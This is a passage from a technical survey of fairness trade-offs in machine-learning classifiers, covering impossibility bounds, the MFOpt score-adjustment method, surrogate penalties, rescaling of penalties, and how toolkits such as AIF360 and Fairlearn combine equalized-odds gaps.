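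### Lower limits on the gaps

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved an approximate theorem alongside the exact one for scores. They let calibration and the two balance conditions each fail by a factor of up to 1 ± ε. Either the base rates then differ by at most f(ε), or people with positive outcomes have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

$$f(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\cdot\max\left(1,\;3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac34\right)$$

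The square root makes the result weak except at very small tolerances. At ε = 0.01, f is 0.105. The base rates in the training-course example are 0.3 apart, so future finishers would need an average score of about 0.9, far above the averages of 0.68 and 0.54 under the calibrated score built earlier. At ε = 0.05, f is 0.32, which exceeds the difference in base rates, so the theorem puts no limit on the example.

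Matsui Smola and Smola get a limit that is linear in the gaps. Let d₁ be the difference between A's and B's average scores among people with positive outcomes, and d₀ the difference among people with negative outcomes. For a calibrated score,

$$(p_A-p_B)\,(FNR_A+FPR_A)=p_B\,d_1+(1-p_B)\,d_0$$

Here FPR_A is the average score of the people in A with negative outcomes, and FNR_A is one minus the average score of those with positive outcomes. The right side is a weighted average of the two gaps, so the larger gap cannot be smaller than the left side. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19. The gaps are 0.14 and 0.20, so the larger one is close to its lower limit. To get both below 0.05, the developer would need scores accurate enough to cut the sum of A's two error rates from 0.64 to 0.17. If the base rates were only 12 points apart, as in the COMPAS data, the lower limit for scores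 with the same error rates would be 0.08.

If calibration is relaxed so that the average score may miss the base rate by 0.05 in each group, in opposite directions, the limit falls from 0.19 to 0.09 for the same error rates. The same relaxation helps demographic parity less. In the example, it reduces the gap in average scores only from 0.3 to 0.2.

For yes-or-no labels, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that

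$$\text{selection gap}+\text{error-rate gap}\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|\cdot|TPR-FPR|$$

in each group. M1 reaches this limit exactly, as any rule with equal error rates does, with a total of 0.18. M2's gaps add up to 0.55. The only way to reduce M1's total is to give up some of its ability to tell future finishers from dropouts. For instance, the developer could apply M1 and A's rule to a random half of the applicants and reject everyone else. The selection gap would halve to 0.09 and the error rates would stay equal, but the overall error would rise from 0.20 to 0.275, and the gap in predictive values would remain 0.30. Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. Any rule for these two groups with equal error rates and a selection gap of 0.05 has an overall error of at least 0.29, when rejecting everybody has an error of 0.35.

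Matsui Smola and Smola also computed the best achievable combinations on their three datasets, using a linear program with a random cutoff for each group. The best rules lay on the straight line given by the limit, up to the most informative rule with equal error rates. Past that point, extra predictive power came only from the group easier to predict. Methods that try to learn fair features mostly fell well short of the line, so a developer using one of them could often reduce both gaps without losing predictive power.

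### Separation and sufficiency at ordinary accuracy

Gultchin and colleagues refine the approximate theorem for labels. They call two rates nearly equal if each is at most e^ε times the other plus a much smaller amount δ. They also assume that base rates and selection rates stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. If separation and sufficiency both nearly hold, then at least one of the following is true:

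- the model is nearly perfect in both groups: the true positive rate, the true negative rate and the predictive values of both labels are all close to 1
- the model is nearly always wrong, with all four rates close to 0
- the odds of a positive outcome are nearly equal in the two groups

The refinement matters because Kleinberg and his co-authors measured perfect prediction by the average score of people with positive outcomes, which can be high when the labels are terrible. Gultchin and colleagues give an example with one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and N false negatives. Take N = 99. The model labels 2 of the 102 people correctly. But the people labelled negative have a calibrated score of 0.99, so people with positive outcomes average 0.985. (The new theorem deals with this case partly by excluding it, since almost everyone in the example has a positive outcome.)

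The proof rests on ratios. Rearranging Chouldechova's identity for the two groups gives

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B}=\frac{FPR_A}{FPR_B}\cdot\frac{TPR_B}{TPR_A}\cdot\frac{PPV_A/(1-PPV_A)}{PPV_B/(1-PPV_B)}$$

In the training-course example the left side is 4, so the three factors on the right must multiply to 4 whatever rule the developer picks. They are 1, 1 and 4 under M1, and 5.33, 0.75 and 1 under M2. If every rate is well away from 0 and 1, small gaps make all three factors close to 1, so the base odds must be close too. When rates are near 0, a small gap can still produce a large factor. For example, false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only one percentage point but by a factor of two. A nearly perfect model can therefore have small gaps on every criterion even when the base odds differ.

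The theorem shows that small gaps imply high accuracy. Gultchin and colleagues also infer the converse from it, that a fairly accurate classifier can keep both kinds of violation small, but the theorem does not establish this. Its bounds contain unspecified constants, so it gives no number for a model that is right 70% or 80% of the time. The converse is true for a nearly perfect model, because rates close to 1 cannot differ much.

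The gaps can be large at ordinary levels of accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a cutoff of 0.5, the predictive values are 73.1% and 68.5% respectively, less than five points apart. But the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%.

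The models that Gultchin and colleagues trained to reduce the largest violation fit the same pattern. On a dataset of coloured digits with base rates of 69% and 29%, a model with an error of about 4% had gaps between 0.033 and 0.04 on all four rates. On American school records, the base rates were closer, at 48% and 31%, but grades are much harder to predict, and the gap in predictive values was still 0.21.

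### Counting the feasible models

Bell and colleagues instead start with the largest gap a practitioner would accept and ask how many models stay within it.

Their cleanest result uses accuracy in place of predictive value. Let τ be the tolerance on the gaps in false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy, and let d be the difference in base rates. Writing out the accuracy of each group and subtracting shows that the first group's false negative and false positive rates can differ by at most 2τ/d. If one plots all possible pairs of these rates in a unit square, the feasible pairs form a strip along the diagonal with area

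$$\frac{4\tau}{d}-\frac{4\tau^2}{d^2}$$

With a tolerance of five points, the strip covers 75% of the square when base rates are 20 points apart and 56% when they are 30 points apart. Every pair is feasible once the tolerance reaches half the difference in base rates.

Replacing accuracy with predictive value makes the equations too awkward for a formula of this kind, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions by computer. They rounded each rate to the nearest hundredth and had a constraint solver list every combination that satisfied Chouldechova's identity in both groups, for base rates from 1% to 99%. They found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.1. These totals depend on the rounding, so they are meaningful only in comparison with each other. At a tolerance of 0.05, solutions were plentiful when the base rates differed by less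 than 20 points. They became scarcer as the base rates diverged and as both moved away from 50%. Base rates of 40% and 50% left more solutions than 10% and 20%, because the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second.

Bell and colleagues then looked for feasible selections in five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese student records, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes survey and the American Community Survey. An integer program picked a list of people of a given size, subject to tolerances on the gaps in false negative rate, false positive rate and predictive value, and with a predictive value of at most 70%. Of 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute, only 3 had no feasible list of any size. Some of the results are:

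| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Feasible list sizes (share of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam, rural and urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 5–90% |
| Travel time, four racial groups | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5–55% |
| Diabetes risk, women and men | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5–10% |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | none |
| Ukrainian exam, men and women | 10.7%, 4.3% | none |

A tighter cap on selection made feasible lists more common. Bell and colleagues argue that a calibrated model that selects fewer people selects those more likely to be true positives, and that the resulting higher predictive values leave more feasible combinations. In the diabetes row, the gaps may also be small because short lists keep the rates low. A list of 5% of the patients, with a predictive value of 70%, includes about 6% of those at risk and 4% of the others. Rates that low can easily stay within a few points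 of each other across groups, even if a patient at risk is twice as likely to be listed in one group as in the other.

The larger problem is that the integer program chose its lists using the true outcomes. Bell and colleagues correctly argue that if a fair list exists, so does a model that selects it, since a function could memorise who is on the list. But nobody can use such a function on new applicants. The experiment shows that small gaps are mathematically possible, but not whether a model can achieve them using the available features.

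The training-course example shows the difference. A's rule stays fixed, with a true positive rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a predictive value of 0.8. A tolerance of 0.05 on all three rates lets the three factors in the odds identity multiply to 1.9, which allows a base rate in B as low as 35%. A tolerance of 0.1 raises the product to 3.9 and allows a base rate of 21%, almost exactly B's 20%, so by this count ten-point gaps are very nearly feasible. But the rule that achieves them has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in group B, which halves both of A's error rates. If the developer can only mix M1 and M2, the error-rate and predictive-value gaps can be reduced together only to 0.14 each, at t = 0.29.

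### MFOpt: moving people between score bins

Bell and colleagues leave finding a feasible model as an open problem, but cite one attempt by Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022). *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* describes their method, MFOpt, which adjusts the scores of a finished model. MFOpt does not use the true outcomes of the people it is applied to, so its results on new data are a better test of what developers can achieve.

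MFOpt sorts the scores into bins, usually 50. For each group g it then chooses a probability x of moving a person from bin b to bin b′. Three tolerances restrict the result. In every new bin:

- the shares of the two groups that land there may differ by at most ε_DP (demographic parity)
- the shares of the groups' positives that land there may differ by at most ε_EO, and likewise for negatives (equalized odds)
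- the fractions of people there with positive outcomes may differ by at most ε_PP (predictive parity)

MFOpt picks the solution within these limits that moves scores the least on average. Further constraints keep part of each bin in place, limit how far any score can move, and require that higher bins still contain a larger fraction of positives.

The demographic-parity and equalized-odds constraints are linear in the movement probabilities, and a computer can solve large linear problems quickly. Predictive parity is harder because both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction of positives in a bin depend on the movement probabilities. If one group's fraction were fixed, multiplying through by the other group's denominator would make the constraint linear. When both groups' fractions vary, multiplying through produces products of unknowns. The feasible set is then no longer convex,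 so the average of two acceptable solutions may be unacceptable, and an ordinary solver can stop at a local optimum even if a better solution exists elsewhere.

Hsu and colleagues handle this in two steps. They first define new variables for the number of people in each bin and the fraction of them who are positive, which leaves one product per bin and group. They then write one factor of each product in binary digits, so that each product becomes a sum of terms that a mixed-integer linear program can represent. Such a program also gives a lower bound on the best possible objective, so the developer can tell how much improvement might remain. After ten minutes on each of eight tasks, the average remaining margin ranged from 1.7% to 17%. A standard local solver did nearly as well on most tasks but often failed to converge on COMPAS. Its adjusted scores there had an average AUC of 0.51, against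 0.74 for the integer program. (AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing.)

### What MFOpt achieved on test data

In their broadest experiment, Hsu and colleagues used census data from western American states. They trained a random forest for each of six outcomes, set MFOpt to halve all three gaps on the training data, and measured the worst gap in any bin on held-out data. The averages over 20 trials were:

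| Outcome | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 0.031 → 0.021 | 0.040 → 0.027 | 0.174 → 0.148 |
| Income | 0.017 → 0.013 | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.199 → 0.151 |
| Moving house | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.047 → 0.033 | 0.197 → 0.174 |
| Health insurance | 0.060 → 0.032 | 0.068 → 0.058 | 0.373 → 0.205 |
| Poverty | 0.025 → 0.015 | 0.040 → 0.023 | 0.131 → 0.117 |
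| Public coverage | 0.030 → 0.020 | 0.040 → 0.024 | 0.159 → 0.144 |

All eighteen gaps fell, and AUC never dropped by more than 0.001. This is good evidence that a developer can partly reduce several fairness violations in models trained for accuracy alone, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, none of the gaps fell by half, and the predictive-parity gap fell by only 9% to 15% on four of the six outcomes.

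A direct comparison with the method of Pleiss and colleagues was less favourable on predictive parity. Here the task was to predict poverty in eastern states, and MFOpt's tolerances were half of the smaller gap left by the original forest or the rival method:

| | Original forest | Pleiss and colleagues | MFOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
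| Equalized-odds gap | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Predictive-parity gap | 0.147 | 0.415 | 0.155 |

MFOpt cut the first two gaps by half or more. The predictive-parity gap rose slightly, by much less than the margin of error of 0.029. Even on the training data, it fell only from 0.141 to 0.132. Hsu and colleagues suggest that random forests may be the cause, because their scores are often poorly calibrated, and recommend calibrating the scores before applying MFOpt. The predictive-parity gap matters most because it started out several times larger than the other two in every comparison.

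### Why small tolerances can permit large gaps

MFOpt's demographic-parity gap of 0.011 can't be compared directly with the five-point tolerance of Bell and colleagues, because MFOpt's figure is the gap in a single bin. With 50 bins, a typical bin holds 2% of people, so a gap of 0.011 is more than half of the bin's usual share. If a bank approved everyone in the top 25 bins, and each bin had a gap of that size in the same direction, the approval rates would differ by more than 25 points.

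The same addition explains how MFOpt can satisfy three conflicting criteria at tolerances that look strict. A group's base rate is the sum, over bins, of the share of the group in the bin times the fraction of positives there. Two groups' base rates can therefore differ by at most

$$\varepsilon_{PP}+\tfrac12\times(\text{number of bins})\times\varepsilon_{DP}$$

In the solver comparison, Hsu and colleagues set every tolerance to 0.03 and used 50 bins. These settings are compatible with base rates 78 percentage points apart, so the conflict between independence and sufficiency hardly restricts them. At zero tolerance, their definitions would still face the strict trade-offs of the theorem for scores, contrary to what they suggest, because the new bins are a score with 50 possible values and the exact theorems apply to any score.

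By contrast, the worst-bin measure probably overstates the gap in predictive parity. The worst of 50 bins may contain few people from one group, and a small sample can produce a large gap by chance. Even with a worst-bin gap of 0.15, the groups' predictive values could be much closer among everyone above a cutoff. Small bins may also explain some of the 0.415 gap recorded for Pleiss and colleagues' method, which is designed to preserve calibration. Hsu and colleagues warn that worst-bin gaps from 10 bins and from 50 bins are not comparable.

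The choice of tolerance matters as much as the choice of measure. Bell and colleagues recommend setting it in advance with the people affected, since almost any model counts as fair if the tolerance is loose enough. The same tolerance is also harder to meet in some datasets than in others. In their results, no list was feasible for the Ukrainian exam, where base rates differed by 6 points, but many were feasible for travel time, where they differed by 21.

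### Later responses

Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that developers should keep conflicting metrics, because each represents a view of fairness that some group of people holds, and that researchers should work out acceptable "tolerance bands" instead of trying to remove the conflict. They cite Bell and colleagues as evidence that the theorems overstate the trade-offs in practice. In this position paper, they do not repeat the experiments, and they say Bell and colleagues used 18 datasets, when they used five. But the case for keeping several metrics doesn't depend on the gaps being small. If anything, it is stronger when the gaps are large, because dropping a metric then hides more.

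Technical work in 2026 has made the most progress on narrower problems. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) characterises the whole Pareto front between performance and a single fairness score, but its result does not extend to several scores, so it does not cover even equalized odds. Matsui Smola and Smola's linear program handles the selection and error-rate gaps together but leaves out predictive value, which made MFOpt's problem non-convex and was the quantity MFOpt had the most trouble improving.

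## Turning criteria into penalties that can be added or compared

MFOpt adjusts the scores of a trained model, so it can work directly with shares of people. Reducing gaps during training is harder because gradient-based training needs a slope, and a count of people does not provide a usable one. Suppose the model gives each person a score f and selects everyone whose score is above 0. Moving a score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the selection rate unchanged, so the slope of the gap is zero, while moving it from −0.01 to 0.01 makes the rate jump.

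A surrogate replaces the jump with a smoother function φ. The selection gap becomes

$$\left|\,\text{average of }\varphi(f)\text{ in A}-\text{average of }\varphi(f)\text{ in B}\,\right|$$

The gaps in true and false positive rates use the same formula, restricted to people with positive and negative outcomes, respectively. Whether a small penalty guarantees a small gap depends on φ.

### Surrogates for the selection gap

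Take ten people from each of two groups. In A, five people score 1 and five score −1. In B, one person scores 9 and nine score −1. The model selects half of A and a tenth of B, so the true gap is 0.40. The common surrogates give very different answers (σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1):

| φ(f) | Average in A | Average in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
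| f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(0, f) | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
| tanh(max(0, f)) | 0.381 | 0.100 | 0.281 |
| tanh(3·max(0, f)) | 0.498 | 0.100 | 0.398 |
| σ(f) | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.158 |
| σ(5f) | 0.500 | 0.106 | 0.394 |

The linear surrogate, φ(f) = f, compares the groups' average scores. It is equivalent to a method in *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) that limits the covariance between a person's group and their score. The covariance equals the gap in average scores multiplied by N_A·N_B/N², where N_A and N_B are the group sizes and N is their total. For a linear model this penalty is convex, so a solver can reliably find the best solution.

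But the best solution may be unfair. In the example, one very high score in B makes the penalty zero despite a gap of 40 points. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, found such extreme scores for 7.6% of people in the Adult census data and 5.1% in COMPAS, nearly all of them on the positive side of the cutoff. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, point out that the linear surrogate also ignores where the cutoff is. Moving the cutoff is equivalent to adding a constant to every score, which changes both averages equally. In the example, raising the cutoff to 2 reduces the true gap to 0.10, and lowering it to −2 selects everybody and closes the gap, but the penalty stays at zero.

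Flexible models make this worse. When Lohaus and colleagues trained a kernel classifier with little regularisation on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, tightening the limit on the linear surrogate had no effect on the true gap. Such a model can change a few scores a lot, which brings the groups' average scores together while changing hardly any predicted labels.

The surrogate min(0, f) is zero for every positive score, so high scores no longer distort it. It gives the right result in the example only because every rejected person scores −1. If the nine rejected people in B scored −0.56 instead, both averages would be −0.50 and the penalty would be zero. The surrogate also makes the constraint non-convex. Wu and colleagues tried to restore convexity in 2019 by using one surrogate to bound the gap from above and another to bound it from below. On the test data of Lohaus and colleagues,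 no classifier could satisfy both bounds when they shared a tolerance of 1.13 or less, although the gap itself can never exceed 1.

### Steeper and bounded surrogates

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, propose φ(f) = tanh(c·max(0, f)). This is 0 below the cutoff and rises towards 1 above it, more steeply for larger c. At c = 3 the surrogate in the example is almost exact, but its gradient is poorer. The curve is nearly flat far above the cutoff and completely flat below it, so rejected people contribute nothing to the penalty's gradient. Training can therefore close the gap only through changes that affect the scores of people the model already selects.

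A sigmoid with adjustable steepness, σ(cf), has some slope on both sides of zero. Yao and colleagues found that, with a linear classifier on three datasets, it gave smaller gaps than the unbounded surrogates and its results varied less between runs. They also tried rescaling one group's surrogate during training to keep the surrogate gap equal to the counted gap. This helped the unbounded surrogates but sometimes made the bounded ones slightly worse.

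*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) adds a smoothed step function. It is based on a ramp that equals f + ½ near the cutoff, 0 below that range and 1 above it. Each of the ramp's two corners comes from an expression of the form max(u, 0). Replacing this with ½(u + √(u² + μ)), for a small positive μ, rounds the corners.

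A bounded surrogate comes with a guarantee. Suppose that everyone's value of φ is within γ of their label, 0 or 1. Each group's average is then within γ of its selection rate, so

$$\text{true gap}\;\le\;\text{surrogate gap}+2\gamma$$

Khatti and colleagues state this with γ in place of 2γ, which is slightly too strong. If everyone in A has a value of 0.9 and everyone in B has 0.1, then γ is 0.1 and the surrogate gap is 0.8, but the true gap is 1.

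The guarantee is useful only if few people are near the cutoff or the curve is steep. In an experiment on law-school and census data, Khatti and colleagues required the lower selection rate to be at least a given fraction of the higher one. With an unscaled sigmoid, the surrogate met the requirement but the actual decisions missed it by a wide margin. This is probably because their networks output numbers between 0 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the distance to the cutoff is at most 0.5, so the sigmoid only ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of the two groups' average sigmoid values therefore cannot fall below 0.61, even if the model selects all of one group and none of the other. Multiplying the distance by 50 brought the actual ratios close to the required ones.

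Yao and colleagues warn that steep curves weaken the gradient, as do Padh and colleagues. At a distance of 0.2 from the cutoff, the slope of σ(50f) is about a hundredth of the slope of σ(f). Khatti and colleagues did not find training any harder at this steepness, but they used a specialised constrained optimiser, so the result may not carry over to ordinary gradient descent.

One can also keep a crude surrogate but use it only to adjust which group the model's decisions favour. Lohaus and colleagues penalise a signed convex surrogate, so raising λ gradually shifts the advantage from one group to the other. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ. A search over λ can then find a model whose true gap is close to zero.

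### Why predictive value is harder

A true positive rate is an average over a fixed set of people. In group B of the training-course example, these are the 200 people who would finish, whatever the model does. With predictive value, training changes the denominator as well as the numerator, the same difficulty that MFOpt faced. Writing φᵢ for a person's surrogate value and yᵢ for their outcome (1 or 0),

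$$PPV=\frac{\sum_i y_i\varphi_i}{\sum_i \varphi_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,PPV}{\partial \varphi_i}=\frac{y_i-PPV}{\sum_j\varphi_j}$$

The slope for one person depends on how the model treats everyone else. Under M2, 120 of the 150 people selected in B would finish, so the predictive value is 0.80. Selecting one more future dropout lowers it to 0.795. If the model selected only ten people, eight of whom would finish, selecting one more dropout would lower it from 0.80 to 0.73.

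*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) classifies predictive parity as a linear-fractional constraint and notes that an earlier framework for linear constraints could not handle it. As with MFOpt, the condition becomes linear if the positive predictive value is fixed at a target v, so that Σφᵢ(yᵢ − v) = 0 in each group. But someone has to choose v, and a model that selects nobody also meets the condition.

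### The constant-prediction trap

Trivial models that give everybody the same label have no gap between groups in selection rates or error rates, though their predictive value is undefined if they select nobody. A lottery also closes both gaps, and Wei and Niethammer (2021) observe in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that a completely random classifier is fair by almost all measures.

Only the error term stops training from reaching these solutions. Suppose the developer in the training-course example minimises error plus λ times the selection gap, and can choose M1, M2 or rejecting everybody, which has an error of 0.35. M2 is best when λ is below 0.26, M1 when λ is between 0.26 and 0.83, and rejecting everybody when λ is above 0.83.

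Training can end up close to such a solution without obvious warning. Khatti and colleagues imposed two ratio constraints together on the Adult data, each at 0.8, and report that their method met both almost exactly. Accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 81.4% and 84.6% when they imposed one constraint at a time. But labelling everybody negative is 75.6% accurate on this data. Their figures imply that, out of 26,048 people, the trained network classified 32 more correctly than this constant prediction would have. Its accuracies for men and women separately are also almost the same as the constant prediction's. The network had probably learned to select almost nobody, though the paper presents the result as evidence that the method can handle several criteria.

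Comparing every penalised model with the best constant prediction would reveal the problem. Measuring the gap as a ratio also gives some protection. Applying M1 and A's rule to a random half of the applicants and rejecting the rest halves the difference in selection rates, as shown earlier, but leaves their ratio at 0.64. This change therefore reduces a penalty based on the difference but not one based on the ratio.

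### Units and rescaling

Differences and ratios also use different scales. Equality corresponds to a difference of 0 but a ratio of 1 in Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit. A covariance has no fixed range, because it depends on the scale of the scores and the sizes of the groups. It equals the gap in average scores multiplied by N_A·N_B/N², which is 0.22 for men and women in the Adult dataset but only 0.046 for the two age groups in a bank-marketing dataset, where one group is about twenty times as large as the other.

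Units affect both ways of combining penalties, because a penalty with large numbers dominates a sum and may alone determine a maximum. Under M1, the selection gap is 0.18 and the predictive-value gap is 0.30, so predictive value is the larger violation. If the developer instead measures selection as one minus the ratio of the rates, the selection violation becomes 0.36 and is the larger of the two.

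Developers therefore often rescale the penalties before combining them. Three methods are available:

- **Dividing by the initial value.** Padh and colleagues divide the gradient of each loss by that loss's value before training starts.
- **Min–max rescaling.** Wei and Niethammer first train one model for accuracy alone and another for fairness alone. They record the smallest and largest values of each objective across mini-batches (the small samples used for each training step), subtract the smallest, and divide by the range.
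- **Dividing by a tolerance.** The developer decides how large a gap is acceptable for each criterion, and a rescaled value of 1 then means that the gap is at its limit.

These methods can favour different models. M1 has selection, error-rate and predictive-value gaps of 0.18, 0 and 0.30, and M2 has gaps of 0.35, 0.20 and 0. An untrained model labels people almost at random, so assume that its selection and error-rate gaps are both 0.02. Its predictive values are then simply the base rates, which differ by 0.30. For min–max rescaling, take the smaller and larger gap of the two rules as the range. For the tolerances, suppose that the developer accepts 0.20 for selection, 0.10 for error rates and 0.05 for predictive value. Leaving the error term aside, the combined penalties are:

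| Rescaling | Sum, M1 | Sum, M2 | Maximum, M1 | Maximum, M2 | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 | M1 |
| Initial values | 10 | 27.5 | 9 | 17.5 | M1 |
| Min–max | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | M1 by the sum, a tie by the maximum |
| Tolerances | 6.9 | 3.75 | 6 | 2 | M2 |

Dividing a gap by a number is the same as giving it a weight, so each method implies a judgement about which gaps matter. Dividing by initial values gives the selection and error-rate gaps fifteen times the weight of the predictive-value gap, only because an untrained model happens to do well on them. If training started from M2, the method would fail because it would divide by an initial gap of zero. Min–max rescaling depends on the most extreme mini-batches in the preliminary runs. Its subtraction step lowers every model's total by the same amount, so it does not affect which model has the smallest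 sum, but it can change which gap is the largest.

Tolerances are the best of the three. They too can be arbitrary, but a developer has to state them openly, and the people affected can dispute them.

### Noise in small groups and mini-batches

A measured gap differs from the true one by chance. Yao and colleagues prove that the variance of a measured selection gap is at most ¼(1/N_A + 1/N_B), where N_A and N_B are the group sizes. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard deviation is at most about 0.022. The smaller group affects this bound more because its term is larger.

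Error rates and predictive values are noisier because they use only part of each group, so the same bound applies with smaller counts. In the training-course example, the gap in true positive rates depends on 500 people in A and 200 in B, so its standard deviation can be as high as 0.042. For predictive values under M2, the counts are 500 and 150, and the bound is 0.047. A tolerance of 0.05 on either gap is only slightly larger than these bounds.

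The measured gap is much noisier in mini-batches. In a batch of 64 people, half from each group, its standard deviation can be as high as 0.125. If the group sizes are as unequal as in the bank-marketing data, a random batch of 64 includes about three people from the smaller group on average, and the standard deviation can reach 0.30. About 4% of these batches would have nobody from that group, so the gap couldn't be measured.

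Some of this noise averages out over many batches. Khatti and colleagues show that if every batch includes the same number of people from each group, the signed surrogate gap is correct on average. But penalties usually use the absolute value or the square, which never averages out, because errors in both directions count as violations. With n_A and n_B people from the two groups in a batch,

$$\text{average squared batch gap}=(\text{true gap})^2+\frac{V_A}{n_A}+\frac{V_B}{n_B}$$

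where V_A and V_B are the variances of φ within the groups. For a model that selects exactly half of each group, with 32 people from each in a batch, the penalty averages 0.0156, as much as a real gap of 0.125 would add. The extra terms vanish if everyone in a group gets the same value, so noise also pushes training towards constant predictions. Larger batches reduce the effect.

Balancing the training data can also help. Yao and colleagues made models fairer both by removing people from the larger group and by duplicating people from the smaller one, though accuracy sometimes fell.

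### Penalties that fall only on training data

A large neural network can fit its training data so closely that it makes very few mistakes about anyone in it. The error gaps on that data then almost disappear, with or without a penalty. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested this with a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions:

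| Training | Gap on training data | Gap on validation data | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a penalty can make a model less fair on new data. However, the test set has only 234 images, so the rise from 0.047 to 0.087 may be due to chance. The validation set is better evidence because it has about 45,000 images, and the equalized-odds penalty made no difference there. Applying the penalty to validation data instead of training data did not help either, since the gap was 0.009 on validation data but 0.091 on test data.

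The equal-loss penalty, which compares the average training loss of the two groups, reduced the gap between men and women on the test set. But it increased the gap between age groups, which it did not cover. A developer should therefore measure gaps on data not used in training, and for more groups than the penalty covers.

### Two gaps inside equalized odds

Any single number for equalized odds combines two gaps, one in false positive rates and one in false negative rates. Cherepanova and colleagues, following an earlier paper, print an equalized-odds penalty that divides both kinds of error by the size of the whole group, instead of dividing false positives by the number of people with negative outcomes and false negatives by the number with positive outcomes. When base rates differ between groups, this is a different criterion from equalized odds. Applied to labels, the printed formula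 gives a penalty of 0.12 to M1, which satisfies equalized odds exactly, but only 0.09 to M2, which violates it.

Toolkits use the right denominators but combine the gaps in different ways. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, offers three functions:

- *average_odds_difference* averages the two differences with their signs
- *average_abs_odds_difference* averages their absolute values
- *equalized_odds_difference* returns the larger absolute value

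Fairlearn's *equalized_odds_difference* also returns the larger gap by default, but the developer can ask for the mean instead. With more than two groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates.

The signed average can be zero despite a serious violation. Suppose A's rule keeps its true and false positive rates of 0.80 and 0.20, and B's rule has rates of 0.65 and 0.35. The differences are −0.15 and +0.15, so the signed average is zero. Yet people in B who would finish the course are less likely to get a place than their counterparts in A, and those who would drop out are more likely to get one. The signed average shows whether a model is more lenient towards one group, but not whether it is less accurate for that group. Lower accuracy is a common problem when a group has little data.

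AIF360 nevertheless describes a value of 0 as indicating "equality of odds". According to an April 2024 entry in *Issues*, AIF360's public list of reported problems, the function is not a relaxation of equalized odds. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* uses the same signed average and treats anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable, so the rule for B would pass with a perfect result. Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio* is the code change that introduced the choice between the larger gap and the mean. In the discussion of that change, one participant was surprised that AIF360 let the differences cancel. Another advised reporting the two error rates separately, because a very low rate of one kind of error could offset a very high rate of the other.

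Even without cancellation, the average absolute gap and the larger gap can rank models differently. For example, group A has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, and there are two possible rules for group B. The first gives B rates of 0.60 and 0.20, so the gaps are 0.20 and 0. The second gives B rates of 0.68 and 0.08, so both gaps are 0.12. The first rule is better on the average absolute gap (0.10 against 0.12), but the second is better on the larger gap, which is Fairlearn's default (0.12 against 0.20).

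## The weighted sum

The simplest way to combine several gaps is to multiply each one by a fixed weight and add the results to the error:

$$J(f)=\text{error}(f)+\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i(f)$$

Here Δᵢ is the gap for criterion i, and wᵢ is a weight of zero or more that the developer sets. Wei and Niethammer observe that almost all fairness methods that act during training minimise something of this form. Even an objective with a single penalty is a weighted sum of two terms, the error and one gap.

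The gradient is a weighted sum too:

$$\nabla J=\nabla\,\text{error}+\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\Delta_i$$

In a weighted sum, every penalty affects every training step, and penalties whose gradients point in opposite directions partly cancel. If each gap is an absolute difference, a penalty's gradient does not weaken as its gap shrinks. Squaring the gaps makes each gradient 2Δᵢ∇Δᵢ, so the gradient for a gap of 0.30 is ten times as large as for a gap of 0.03 that is equally sensitive to the model's parameters.

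### Weights as exchange rates

The weights set how much of one gap the developer would trade for another. Suppose the selection and error-rate gaps each have a weight of 1 and the predictive-value gap has a weight of 2. If the predictive-value gap rises by three points and the error stays the same, the sum falls only if the other two gaps shrink by more than six points in total. Error has a weight of 1, so the developer would accept up to two points of extra error to reduce the predictive-value gap by one point.

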